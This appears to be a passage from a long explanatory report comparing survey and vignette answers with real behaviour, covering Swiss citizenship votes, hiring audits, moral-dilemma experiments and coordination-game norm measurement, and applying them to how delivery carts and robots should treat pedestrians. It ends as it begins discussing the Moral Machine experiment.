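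Carson also compared survey values with estimates from behaviour, such as how far people travel to go fishing. Across 616 comparisons, the survey values averaged 0.89 times the behavioural estimates. This is evidence against a general tendency to overstate, but it is weaker than a comparison with actual payments, because economists have to infer what a fishing trip is worth from a statistical model. Carson also reports that published ratios tend to be either close to one or very large, which suggests that economists on each side publish what they expect to find. Both sides also had interests in the outcome. Exxon sponsored research that criticised the method, and Carson has worked for governments seeking damages.

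Carson's best argument is that leaving out a value because nobody can observe it amounts to setting it at zero, while Hausman's is that a number invented during an interview may mislead a court more than no number would. The panel's position, that a good survey is evidence for a court to weigh, is easier to defend than either taking the survey's figure at face value or banning such surveys. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) answered Hausman in *From Hopeless to Curious* without claiming to have settled the dispute, which has continued. According to OECD guidance, governments use contingent valuation widely, although it remains controversial. Later guidance for researchers also stresses that respondents should believe their answers could matter and should have no reason to lie.

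### What carries over to safety ratings

The ratio economists use makes sense only for quantities with a true zero, such as money or distance. A safety rating of 6 out of 7 does not mean twice as much safety as a rating of 3. A designer who wants to measure hypothetical bias around machines should therefore ask people when they would move or whether they would cross.

In Song and colleagues' study of a delivery robot moving at 1 mile an hour, people watching a video chose to move when the robot was 3.4 times as far away as it was when people in the corridor moved. At 7 miles an hour, the ratio was 2.0. The ratio of the times left before the robot arrived, which allows for the faster approach on video, was about 1.2 at the lower speed and 1.5 at the higher one. Because the bias shrinks with speed when measured by distance but grows when measured by time, the study doesn't provide a single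 correction factor that could be applied to other robots.

Safety ratings also don't err in a consistent direction, as the opposite results from Hamburg and from Song and colleagues' robot showed. A cheap-talk warning would have to tell respondents which way they were likely to be wrong, and survey designers don't know. Asking respondents how certain they are might transfer better, at least to questions such as "Would you cross now?", but researchers would still need to watch some real crossings to choose the certainty cut-off.

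The finding that carries over best is that surveys measure comparisons better than totals, a pattern Haghani and colleagues described. The NOAA panel reported that market researchers find surveys better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand. Carson and Groves cite a study of a private good in which surveys gave about the right value for a change in one feature but not for the product as a whole. In Song and colleagues' study, videos likewise gave more accurate results for the effect of speed than for distance.

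People might answer a safety survey less truthfully if its results had consequences. Suppose a mall will slow its carts if ten residents give them an average safety rating below 4 out of 7. Their honest ratings would average 4.5, but three residents who would honestly answer 3 want slower carts, so they answer 1. The average falls to 3.9 and the carts slow down. Those residents lose nothing by exaggerating. Arrow and colleagues had the same worry about asking people to name any sum they liked, since a large figure is "a costless way to make a point".

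The mall could instead hold a vote between two rules and state the average ride time under each. For example, carts could stay behind walking groups, which makes the average ride six minutes, or ask to pass, which makes it four. If the mall will adopt whichever rule gets more votes, people who use the mall have no reason to vote against their own preference. They might still vote for carts to stay behind walking groups and then step aside whenever a cart comes up behind them.

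## Scenario experiments checked against real decisions

Economists found that surveys measure comparisons better than totals, but most of their evidence involves money. Sociologists and political scientists have run similar checks on voting, hiring and helping strangers, using surveys that vary several features of an imagined situation at once. These checks directly test effect prediction, because researchers can compare each feature's effect on the answers with its effect on real decisions.

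### How a scenario experiment works

In a vignette experiment, also called a factorial survey, respondents read a short description with some details chosen at random by a computer. A conjoint experiment presents the details in a table, often with two options side by side. Randomization balances the other details on average, so a researcher can estimate the effect of one detail by subtracting the average response to one version of it from the average response to another.

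Suppose a survey describes a cart coming up behind the respondent and asks whether they would step aside. The cart is slow or fast, and either silent or ringing a bell. The table gives invented figures for the share of respondents who would step aside.

| | Silent | Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Slow cart | 40% | 60% |
| Fast cart | 70% | 74% |

If equal numbers of people see each version, 72% would step aside for a fast cart and 50% for a slow one, so the effect of speed is 22 percentage points. The average effect of the bell is 12 points (67% minus 55%), but it adds 20 points for a slow cart and only 4 for a fast one. With more features, researchers usually estimate all the effects together in a regression, using the same logic.

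Random assignment shows that the bell changed people's answers, but not that a bell would change what they do. To check that, researchers need real decisions in which they know what information people had, and such decisions are rare.

### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted by secret ballot. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) treated these votes as a vignette experiment with real consequences.

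In 2014 they surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities about imaginary applicants. These applicants varied in the details the leaflets had given: sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and integration. Their main analysis covers respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the real referendums.

Applicants' country of origin mattered most in the real votes, and most other details made little difference. Opposition to applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than to similar applicants from the Netherlands.

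Hainmueller and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of five survey designs. They also tried one design on students and staff at a university in Zurich. For each design, they compared 21 effects with those in the real votes. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Design | Average error | Largest error | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
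| Two applicants in a table, respondent must pick one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| University sample, respondent must pick one | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

The best design showed two applicants in a table and let respondents accept or reject each. It almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. In the design most like the real leaflets, which described one applicant in a paragraph, origin had no significant effect.

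Most of the real effects were close to zero, which makes an average error of 2 points less impressive. A survey that found no effects would have missed the four large origin effects by about 17 points each and the rest by a point or two, for an average error of 4 or 5 points. The designs with one applicant did no better than that by this measure.

Hainmueller and colleagues think people paid more attention when they had two applicants to compare. Respondents who accept everyone show no effect of origin, so having more of them shrinks the average effect. Some may sincerely have wanted to accept everyone, but random assignment should have spread them evenly across the designs. Respondents who saw two applicants also spent about 60% more time on the task and did not complain more about its length.

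The survey was much worse at predicting the overall rejection rate. The best design predicted that voters would reject about 21% of the real applicants, but they rejected 37%.

### German employers who saw both versions

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, tried to make a survey match real decisions even more closely. They sent one fictitious application to each of 3,002 German employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded which employers invited the applicant to an interview or assessment. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to take part in a survey about hiring, without mentioning the earlier application. The 480 who completed it each judged eight profiles, with a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate, and then decided whom to invite.

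The researchers varied whether applicants had a German or a Turkish name and whether they had dropped out of college. They expected employers to hide discrimination by name in the survey but to be open about preferences based on education, which is a legitimate reason to prefer one applicant to another.

| Feature | Effect on real invitations | Effect on invitations in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
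| Some college, no degree | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |

Employers discriminated against Turkish names in practice but not in the survey, and they marked down college dropouts only in the survey. Both differences between the survey and the real decisions were statistically significant.

Removing the respondents most likely to give unreliable answers didn't bring the survey results closer to real hiring decisions. Employers who scored low on a scale of giving socially desirable answers showed no more discrimination in the survey than the others did, and neither did those who spent longer on each profile or those who said they took surveys seriously. The match was also no better among employers who made hiring decisions alone or among those who found the profiles realistic.

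Only 16% of the employers completed the survey, and they may have discriminated less than the rest. Forster and Neugebauer checked this by analyzing only the real applications sent to employers who had also answered the survey. But with only 480 applications, the margin of error for the effect of a name would be about nine points either way, so this check can't rule out much.

Here the survey came close to the real level of invitations but did not reproduce the effects, the reverse of the Swiss result. Employers invited 54% of the applicants in reality and 59% in the survey, so the survey would seem accurate to someone who looked only at the totals. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the survey included some applicants with a lower school qualification, whom employers invited less often.

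### Lost emails, criminal records and personal data

Petzold and Wolbring (2019), in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior*, avoided the problem of who chooses to answer by recruiting 280 students at a German university and randomly assigning half to a survey and half to a real test. Students in the real test received an email telling them they had won a scholarship, but it was obviously meant for someone else. Those in the survey saw a picture of the email and said how likely they would be to point out the mistake.

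In the survey, respondents gave the highest possible answer 66.5% of the time, but only 37.9% of the students who received the email replied. Changing the details of the email had more similar effects in the two settings. People were more willing to help when the email was about a full scholarship rather than just money for books, and the scholarship raised real replies by about 20 percentage points. Whether the intended recipient had a German or an Arabic name made no significant difference in either setting.

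The agreement about names is weak evidence because the real test included only 140 students. The margin of error for the effect of a name was about 18 points either way, so the test could easily have missed discrimination as strong as Forster and Neugebauer found among employers.

A better-known study has a similar weakness. Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian (2005) compared what employers in Milwaukee said about hiring former prisoners with how the same employers had treated them. Pager had sent pairs of men to apply for entry-level jobs, and one man in each pair claimed to have a criminal record. In a later telephone survey, 62% of employers said they were somewhat or very likely to hire a man recently released from prison after a drug conviction. But the employers had called back only 17% of the white applicants with a record and 5% of the black ones. Employers who said they were willing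 to hire such a man were no more likely to have called one back.

Other researchers often cite this as proof that survey answers don't predict behaviour. Brauer, Day and Hammond, in *Do Employers "Walk the Talk" After All*, reanalysed the published figures and found that the 156 employers in the comparison made only 11 callbacks to applicants with a record. With so few callbacks, even a strong link between words and actions would have produced a difference of only about 8 points, which the data can't rule out. When they grouped the survey answers differently, for example by separating "very likely" from all other answers, the more willing employers probably called back more often, though this was far from certain.

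Their criticism concerns individual prediction, so the gap between 62% and the low callback rates remains. That gap could exist even if employers answered the survey honestly, because the survey described one man on his own, while the real employers could choose an equally qualified applicant without a record.

*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) used a larger sample to test whether stated willingness predicts what individuals do. In Hungary, 769 people rated how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data under various conditions. Nine months later, the researchers asked them for the data. About 35% of those with the highest willingness score donated, compared with 8% of those with the lowest. The overall correlation was 0.28, which is high enough to help decide whom to invite but too low to predict what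 a particular person will do.

The survey was misleading about what kind of person donates. People who described themselves as more open to new experiences said they were more willing to donate, but were no more likely to do so. Education had no significant effect on willingness, yet fewer than 10% of the least educated were likely to donate, compared with over 30% of university graduates. Donating meant downloading files from several websites and uploading them, and people may not have considered how difficult that would be. A similar problem could arise if designers ask older people whether they would step off a path for a cart, since the answers may show whether they are willing but not whether they can do it quickly.

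### Why the results disagree

The choice of respondents matters. In Switzerland, a university sample used the same survey design as one group of ordinary voters, but its answers were much further from the real votes than that group's. The university respondents penalised German and Austrian applicants but not Turkish or Yugoslav ones. A designer who tests a delivery robot on engineering students should expect the same kind of problem. But surveying the people who make the real decisions is not enough to solve it. Forster and Neugebauer surveyed the same employers who had received the applications, and the answers still did not predict the employers' decisions well.

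Familiarity with the decision doesn't explain the disagreement either. The Swiss respondents had voted in such referendums, and the German employers, 94% of whom helped to choose apprentices, had if anything more practice.

Petzold and Wolbring suggest that surveys work when people feel little pressure to give a respectable answer, or when acting respectably takes little effort in real life. Replying to a stray email takes a minute, but inviting someone to an interview commits an employer to hours of work, which the employer can avoid in a survey while still appearing fair. *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data* (Whiting and Ma, 2020) surveyed 1,897 people in rural China and found that vignettes overstated how many would take legal action over land disputes, especially expensive steps such as going to court. The vignettes and the real-world data also gave different results for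 the effects of political connections and legal knowledge.

The Swiss votes are harder to fit into this explanation. Petzold and Wolbring count them among decisions with little social pressure, but Hainmueller and colleagues considered naturalisation politically sensitive and therefore a particularly difficult test, because respondents might hide their prejudices in a survey. Privacy may have helped, since people voted by secret ballot and answered the survey online. But German employers also made their decisions in private and answered online, and social pressure can't easily explain why they were wrong about college dropouts.

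The Swiss and German studies also differ in how closely the survey resembled the real decision, which may matter more. A Swiss voter read a few facts about a stranger and marked yes or no, which is almost the same task as answering a survey. A German employer compared each real applicant with the others who had applied that month, but the researchers had to invent those competitors for the survey. An employer with few applicants might welcome a college dropout whom they would reject from a list of eight. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the Swiss study was an unusually easy test for a survey to pass, because voting is much more like filling in a questionnaire than walking around a cart is.

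### Moral choices about money, shocks and meals

Respondents to a survey about how machines should treat people make moral judgements as well as predictions. Psychologists have compared imagined and real moral choices in a few experiments and sometimes found very large differences.

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another participant would receive 20 electric shocks. They could spend up to £1 on each shock to make it milder or prevent it, and could multiply whatever they kept by up to ten. The other participant was working with the researchers, and the video of the shocks was prerecorded. On average, people kept £12.52. A separate group of 26, who read a short description of the experiment, said they would keep an average of £1.53. Of the 88 people the researchers had asked to predict the results, 74% expected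 people to do less harm when the shocks were real.

The wording of the question may account for some of this gap. The written version asked people whether they would spend the £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep the money, so someone who would have split it had no obvious way to say so. People in the real experiment chose an amount 20 times. The average and spread of the written answers are what would result if two people had kept all the money and the other 24 had kept none.

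FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more detailed versions, still with imaginary money and shocks. The first gave a longer description, and the second had people make all 20 choices on a computer. In the third and most realistic, people also met the other participant and felt a mild sample shock. The amount people kept rose with each version, and in the third it was about the same as in the real experiment. This suggests that an imagined choice can match a real one if people experience enough of the situation, although only 15 people took part in the third version. The sample shock may also have made people less generous because it didn't hurt much. People in the real experiment rated it 3.25 out of 10.

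Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, studied a version of the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They showed 192 students a cage of five mice and a cage with one, and told them that the five mice would get a painful shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Of these students, 84% pressed the button, while only 66% of another 83 students said they would.

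The students had also judged ten written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Those who approved more strongly of the sacrifice were not significantly more likely to press the button for real, but they had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable. The written answers therefore predicted people's feelings better than their actions, and safety ratings may likewise be a poor guide to how people will move around machines.

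However, the evidence that the dilemmas failed to predict behaviour is weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. Among students who only imagined the mice, each extra point of approval on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14. Among those with real mice, the estimate was 1.35, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the relationship could be absent or just as strong as it was among students who imagined the mice. Bostyn and colleagues calculated that their data favoured no relationship by more than five to one, but that ratio depends on how strong a relationship they considered plausible beforehand.

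Other psychologists objected to the study. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) rejected the idea that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real ones. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, questioned whether the students believed the shocks were real. On average, the students were 55% sure that no shock would happen. Colman and colleagues also pointed out that most trolley research is about what people judge to be right, and that Bostyn and colleagues had not asked whether pressing the button was right.

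They had found the opposite bias themselves, in an experiment without deception. Participants could click a switch to save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal, but another child would lose one instead. Among British participants, 91% said they would click and 80% did, compared with 73% and 49% among Chinese participants. People were less willing to redirect harm in reality than in the survey, whereas Bostyn's students were more willing, so the same correction wouldn't work for both surveys. The survey correctly showed that British participants were more likely to click, but it understated the difference, at 18 points instead of 31.

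An effect can even reverse direction between an imagined situation and a real one. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014), people judged whether someone at a game show should press a button that would cost another person their winnings. In a real game show, more people thought the button should be pressed if the decision fell to a player than to an audience member. When people only imagined the same show, more thought it should be pressed if the decision fell to an audience member.

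### What a matched test of a moving machine would need

Scenario surveys have been poor at predicting levels of behaviour. The German students overstated how helpful they would be, while Bostyn's students understated their willingness to press the button. The surveys have predicted effects better, but the German employers show that even a careful survey can get them wrong. A designer can reasonably use a scenario experiment to choose which cart behaviours to test in person, but not as a substitute for those tests.

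Petzold and Wolbring argue that a good test should keep the people, setting and features as similar as possible in the survey and in reality, so that only the response differs. For a delivery robot in an office building, researchers could randomly vary its speed and whether it rings a bell each time it approaches someone from behind. For the survey, they would film the same encounters from a walker's position and recruit respondents from the same building.

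The survey would also have to ask about the same behaviour the researchers observe. Pager and Quillian asked about hiring but recorded callbacks. Asking how safe people feel and then measuring when they step aside would create the same mismatch. Showing two robot behaviours side by side might improve the answers, as it did in Switzerland, even though people in a corridor meet one robot at a time.

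Such a test would need many more people than most robot studies have had. Suppose about half of walkers step aside, and a bell raises that by 10 percentage points in the corridor but has no effect in the survey. Researchers would need about 780 people in the corridor to have an 80% chance of detecting the bell's effect. They would need about 3,100 people, half in the corridor and half in the survey, to have the same chance of showing that the bell's effect differs between the two. Hauser and colleagues' experiment with a robot at a door had much of the right structure, but only 13 people met each version.

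Researchers could reduce these numbers by observing the same people repeatedly, which would also let them test whether the survey predicts how each person behaves. But a survey might alert people to the robot and change how they behave, and meeting the robot first might change their answers, so half of the participants could take the survey before meeting the robot and half afterwards. If the survey predicts behaviour only among people who have already met the robot, it will be of little use for designing a robot that people have yet to meet.

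## Whether behaviour is the right test of a norm

Researchers who compare surveys with behaviour usually treat the behaviour as correct and the survey as right or wrong about it. That makes sense if a cart has to predict whether someone will step aside. It is less obviously right if designers want to know what the cart ought to do, as Golchoubian and colleagues did when they drew up their tentative norms. Someone who thinks behaviour is the right test there too could argue as follows:

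1. What people do around a machine shows what they want from it.
2. What people want from a machine determines how it should act.
3. So a survey that fails to predict what people do has failed to find out what they want, and cannot guide how the machine should act.

The first premise is common in economics and the second in AI research. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) write that economists usually assume people's choices reveal their true interests. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, most researchers who try to make AI systems act in line with human values do so by matching the systems to human preferences. Both papers criticise the assumption they describe.

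### What a step to the side reveals

The argument works only if "want" means the same thing in both premises. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mentalist view that a preference is a real state of mind against the behaviourist view that it is only a way of describing what someone does.

If the behaviourist view is right, a walker who steps aside thereby prefers to step aside, so the first premise, that behaviour shows what people prefer, is true by definition. But the preference is then only another name for the walker's movement, and it is hard to see why it should determine how a pod acts. The second premise, that preferences should determine how a pod acts, is more plausible if wants are states of mind. But then a walker can step aside without wanting to, so the first premise can be false.

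The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), argued that people's choices do not depend only on their own preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of his examples, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If they stay silent out of duty, an observer might conclude that neither wants the shorter sentence. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses another of his examples, in which someone declines the last apple in a bowl out of politeness, and an observer can't tell from the choice whether the person wanted it.

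People also make choices they would not defend. Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which choices are a poor guide to a person's interests: the person passively accepts a default, the decision is complex, the person has little experience with it, someone is marketing one of the options, or the good and bad effects come at different times. At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan after six months when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when companies enrolled them automatically and let them leave. The two groups' wishes about retirement probably did not differ that much.

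Two of these conditions applied in Greenwich. Few people there had met a driverless pod before, and many may have moved towards the open side of the path without really deciding to. Walkers may also have moved because they were afraid, or because nobody had given them another path to use.

AI researchers face a mathematical version of this problem when they build systems that work out people's preferences from their choices. A common model assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they want more. For a walker who can step aside or stay put, the model is

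P(step aside) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

Here d is how much more the walker wants to step aside than to stay, and b is how reliably the walker acts on that preference. In Greenwich, 73% of people moved aside for a pod behind them. If every walker had that chance of moving, b × d would be about 1. That product fits walkers who mildly prefer to move and act on the preference fairly reliably (b = 1, d = 1), walkers who strongly prefer to move but act on the preference erratically (b = 0.1, d = 10), and walkers who prefer to stay but tend to do the opposite of what they want (b = −1, d = −1). The last explanation is absurd, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out such cases. Researchers therefore need other knowledge about people, and asking them is one way to get it.

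Beshears and colleagues still rely on behaviour, but they recommend giving more weight to choices that people make actively, after training or after long experience. New credit card holders, for example, pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which is unlikely to mean that beginners like paying fees. Beshears and colleagues also think economists should consider what people say about their goals, but not take it at face value.

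*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticises this way of correcting people's choices. It argues that economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, and then reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, imagine a rational agent trapped inside each human being. There may be no such agent, and a walker may have no settled view about pods for a survey or an observer to discover.

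Giving more weight to experience also has a drawback, because people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, sometimes in oppressive conditions, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. A warehouse worker who has spent a year squeezing past robots may have learned that they are harmless or stopped hoping for wider aisles. The credit card holders, by contrast, could avoid the fees once they understood them.

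### Why a want is not yet a claim on others

Even if observers could read people's wants perfectly from their movements, the second premise would still need defending, because a norm concerns what people may demand of one another. A passenger who is late for a flight wants the cart to push through a crowd. It doesn't follow that the people in the crowd have to let it through, or that the passenger thinks they do.

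Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make several objections to using preferences as the target for AI systems. The first is that preferences come from people's values and reasons, so a record of preferences alone is a poor guide to new situations. For example, two walkers may both prefer a cart to stay behind them, one because overtaking carts frighten her and the other because he thinks pedestrians should have priority indoors. If the cart becomes much quieter and gentler, she may no longer mind being overtaken, but he still will.

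Preferences also change with time and context, so a designer has to decide which ones count. Some are unacceptable, such as a wish to harm someone in anger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, and the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good assistant, for example, would help its user but might refuse to harm others on the user's behalf.

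Adding up many people's preferences doesn't remove the difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. If most say yes, that is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but not of whether the model should do it, because the copyright holders have a claim too. Similarly, if most of the people who label harmful content don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system trained on the majority's labels will reproduce it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people most exposed to a harm should sometimes have more say.

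A defender of the second premise could reply that people also have preferences about rules. The late passenger may want the cart to push through today but prefer a general rule that carts wait. On this view, the machine should follow the preferences people have after considering everyone involved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues might accept some of that, since people can hardly negotiate standards without saying which they prefer. But the reply gives up the first premise to keep the second, because nobody can infer a preference about general rules from one person's step to the side.

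### The case for watching what people do

The best argument for testing a norm by behaviour is that people bear the consequences of what they do. Letting a cart pass takes a few seconds and refusing to do so risks being hit, whereas ticking a box that says carts should always wait requires no sacrifice. If people say they care about a rule but never accept any inconvenience to follow it, designers have reason to doubt how much the rule matters to those people.

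People's behaviour does not always show which norms they hold, even when they have something to lose. A walker who stays in front of a pod that might not stop risks injury, so stepping aside shows at most that the walker cares more about avoiding injury than about keeping their place on the path. The walker may still firmly believe that the pod should have waited.

Survey respondents who have never encountered a cart may also apply a rule from something more familiar, as some respondents to the cart survey did with the road rule about overtaking. They might drop that rule after a week of walking near carts. A mismatch between their answers and behaviour, like the one in Greenwich, would then be a good reason to ask them again, although it would not show which rule is right.

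Observing behaviour can also show that a rule is impractical. Respondents might agree that pedestrians should keep to the right in a mall with carts. If observers find that parents with pushchairs cannot do so near the lifts, the mall needs a different rule, however many people endorsed the first one.

### A resentful walker, a curious one and a child

A woman might step aside for a pod every morning, resent it, and say in a survey that pods should give way to pedestrians. An observer who counted how often she stepped aside would conclude that the survey was wrong about her, and a designer who based rules on that count would let pods keep going on the assumption that people will move. The less the pods yielded, the more people would step aside, and the count would seem to confirm the rule.

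Her answer is better evidence of how she thinks pods should behave around her than her movement is. But her resentment does not settle how they should behave, because the passengers might have a good case for being allowed past on a wide path. A designer should find out her reasons and whether other people on the path would accept them.

A man might walk in front of a pod because he enjoys making it stop. His behaviour shows what he wants about as clearly as behaviour can, so the first premise holds in his case. But it would be strange to infer that people are entitled to hold up pods for fun. He might himself agree that the passengers have a right to complain. The pod should still stop for him, because being a nuisance doesn't make it acceptable to run him over. A designer needs to know how common such people are to predict journey times, and a count would show this much better than a survey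 about good manners.

The third case is the tentative norm, drawn from the cart survey, that a cart should stop completely for a child. Researchers could not have derived this rule by observing adults, because adults move predictably, know what a cart is and can get out of the way. Observing children would show how often they run in front of carts, but not how cautiously a cart should move around them. Even if most children jumped clear in time, few parents would accept that as a reason for carts to keep moving.

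The rule rests on the facts that a child can be badly hurt and cannot be expected to look out for carts. It would hold even if most respondents had preferred a faster ride, so the survey alone doesn't justify it either. Some of the rule's assumptions can be tested. If stopped carts attracted children who then climbed on them, or if the vehicles behind kept running into them, designers might have to protect children in another way.

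### Paying people to guess what others think

Surveys of private opinion, such as the cart survey, do not show whether people share a norm. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber measured norms with a coordination game, in which players earn money by matching other players' answers. They define a norm as a shared judgement of how appropriate each possible action is. This definition covers what people think others should do, but not what they expect others to do.

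They tested the method on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide $10 with a stranger. In the standard version, the decider starts with all $10 and can give away any number of dollars. In the "bully" version, both people start with $5, and the decider can give or take up to $5. The possible final divisions are the same in both. The researchers measured the norms in four steps:

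1. They had 199 people read a description of one version and its 11 possible actions. None of these people played it.
2. Each person rated every action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate.
3. At the end, the researchers picked an action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session. Participants knew about the bonus before they gave their ratings.
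4. The researchers converted the ratings to scores of −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and averaged them.

The bonus gives people a reason to report the view they think most others hold, even if they don't share it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but knows that most people disapprove, will earn more by rating it inappropriate.

| Final division (decider, stranger) | Average rating, standard version | Average rating, bully version |
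|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

People judged taking money to be worse than not giving it, even when the stranger ended up with the same amount. The difference was largest for divisions between the two extremes. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that in the bully version more deciders would split the money equally, and a larger share of those who kept over half would keep everything.

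Then 106 other people made the decision with real money, and both predictions were correct. Leaving out the nine who gave away more than half, 37% split the money equally in the bully version, compared with 17% in the standard version. Among those who kept more than half, 52% kept everything in the bully version, compared with 40% in the standard version.

The ratings alone would have greatly overpredicted how many people would share equally. In the standard version, 83% of raters called an equal split very appropriate, but only about one decider in six chose it. The raters could still have been right about the norm, since they were trying to match other people's judgements and largely agreed.

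To predict choices, Krupka and Weber had to combine the norm with self-interest. They estimated how attractive each action was with the formula

attractiveness = 0.656 × dollars kept + 1.858 × average rating

In the model, one action is exp(difference in attractiveness) times as likely as another. In the standard version, keeping everything has an attractiveness of 5.07 and splitting equally has 4.90, so keeping everything should be about 1.2 times as common. In the bully version, the values are 4.89 and 5.01, and the predicted ratio falls to 0.89. In the standard version, 16 people actually kept everything and 8 split equally, a ratio of 2. In the bully version, 16 kept everything and 18 split equally, a ratio of 0.89. The formula correctly predicts the direction of the change but understates its size.

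The researchers had fitted the formula to these same decisions, so they also tried it on two earlier experiments, one from a paper Weber co-wrote. It generally predicted how changes to the game would affect people's choices, but it predicted more fairness than people showed in a game with only $5 at stake. The method therefore has a good record of predicting the effects of such changes in simple games about money, but the same weights may not apply to people avoiding a cart.

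In one of the earlier experiments, some deciders could leave with $10 instead of playing, and the stranger would never learn that they could have shared it. The average amount shared fell by about half. Raters gave leaving quietly an average of −0.07, compared with −0.80 for playing and keeping everything. Many people who shared when they had to play apparently did so to avoid breaking a norm, and left when they could. People who step aside for a pod may likewise be choosing the least bad option.

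### Trying the method on carts

A designer could describe a cart coming up behind a walking group, list what it might do, and pay respondents for matching each other's ratings of each action. They could also rate what the walkers might do. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that ratings of dictator-game choices were similar whether the raters were deciders, recipients or uninvolved. Testing whether this is also true of carts would be useful, because the passengers and pedestrians in the cart survey disagreed about some behaviours when they gave their own opinions, but they might still agree about what most people consider acceptable.

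The method could give misleading results for unfamiliar machines. People in a coordination game look for any answer that others are likely to choose, and Krupka and Weber acknowledge that they might agree on something that isn't a norm. If respondents have no shared view about carts, they can easily match each other and win the bonus by applying the rules of the road, so paying them could make them borrow from those rules even more. Designers could check for this by repeating the game with people who have lived near carts for several months.

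Even a perfect measurement would only show which norm people share. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many social norms are oppressive. If everyone in a town agreed that poor people should jump aside for rich people's carts, the coordination game would record that agreement correctly, but designers would still not be justified in building carts that relied on it.

### Which answers need checking against behaviour

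Whether a survey answer needs a behavioural check depends on what the question asked.

| Question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|
| Would you step aside for this cart? | Watch whether people step aside. |
| Would a bell make you move sooner? | Compare movements with and without the bell. |
| How safe would you feel? | Ask people during or just after a real encounter. |
| What do most people here do? | Watch what most people do. |
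| What do most people here think the cart should do? | Ask them what they think it should do. |
| What should the cart do? | Examine the reasons, and test any facts they depend on. |

The first two questions are about how people will behave, so a survey that predicts this wrongly has failed. The third is about how people will feel, and how they move is only indirect evidence of that, for the same reasons that ratings were a poor guide to crossing.

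The fourth and fifth questions cover the two beliefs that make up a norm under Bicchieri's definition, and a researcher can check both whether people hold each belief and whether it is true. If people believe that most walkers step aside and a count shows that most don't, their belief is false, but a researcher who reports it has still described their expectations correctly. The count also matters to the designer, because people may stop following a rule once they notice that others don't follow it.

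Answers to the last question are judgements about what is right. They need no behavioural check in themselves, but people often base them on predictions. A respondent might say that a cart should ring its bell before overtaking because the bell will give older people time to move. If tests show that the bell makes them stop in the cart's path, the respondent has a reason to change the answer. Tests of the bell would give no such reason to someone who thinks the cart should stay behind because pedestrians have priority indoors.

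## How the public is asked what AI systems should do

Researchers and AI companies have surveyed far more people than the 116 who answered the cart survey. They have asked what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid killing someone, which principles a chatbot should follow, and which of several chatbot responses is best. People's behaviour can't simply prove these answers wrong, but someone has to turn thousands of them into a rule, and the rule can depend heavily on the method they use.

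### Choosing whom a car should kill

The largest of these exercises was the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the site collected 39.61 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a driverless car that was about to crash and clicked on one of two outcomes. In one example, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it.

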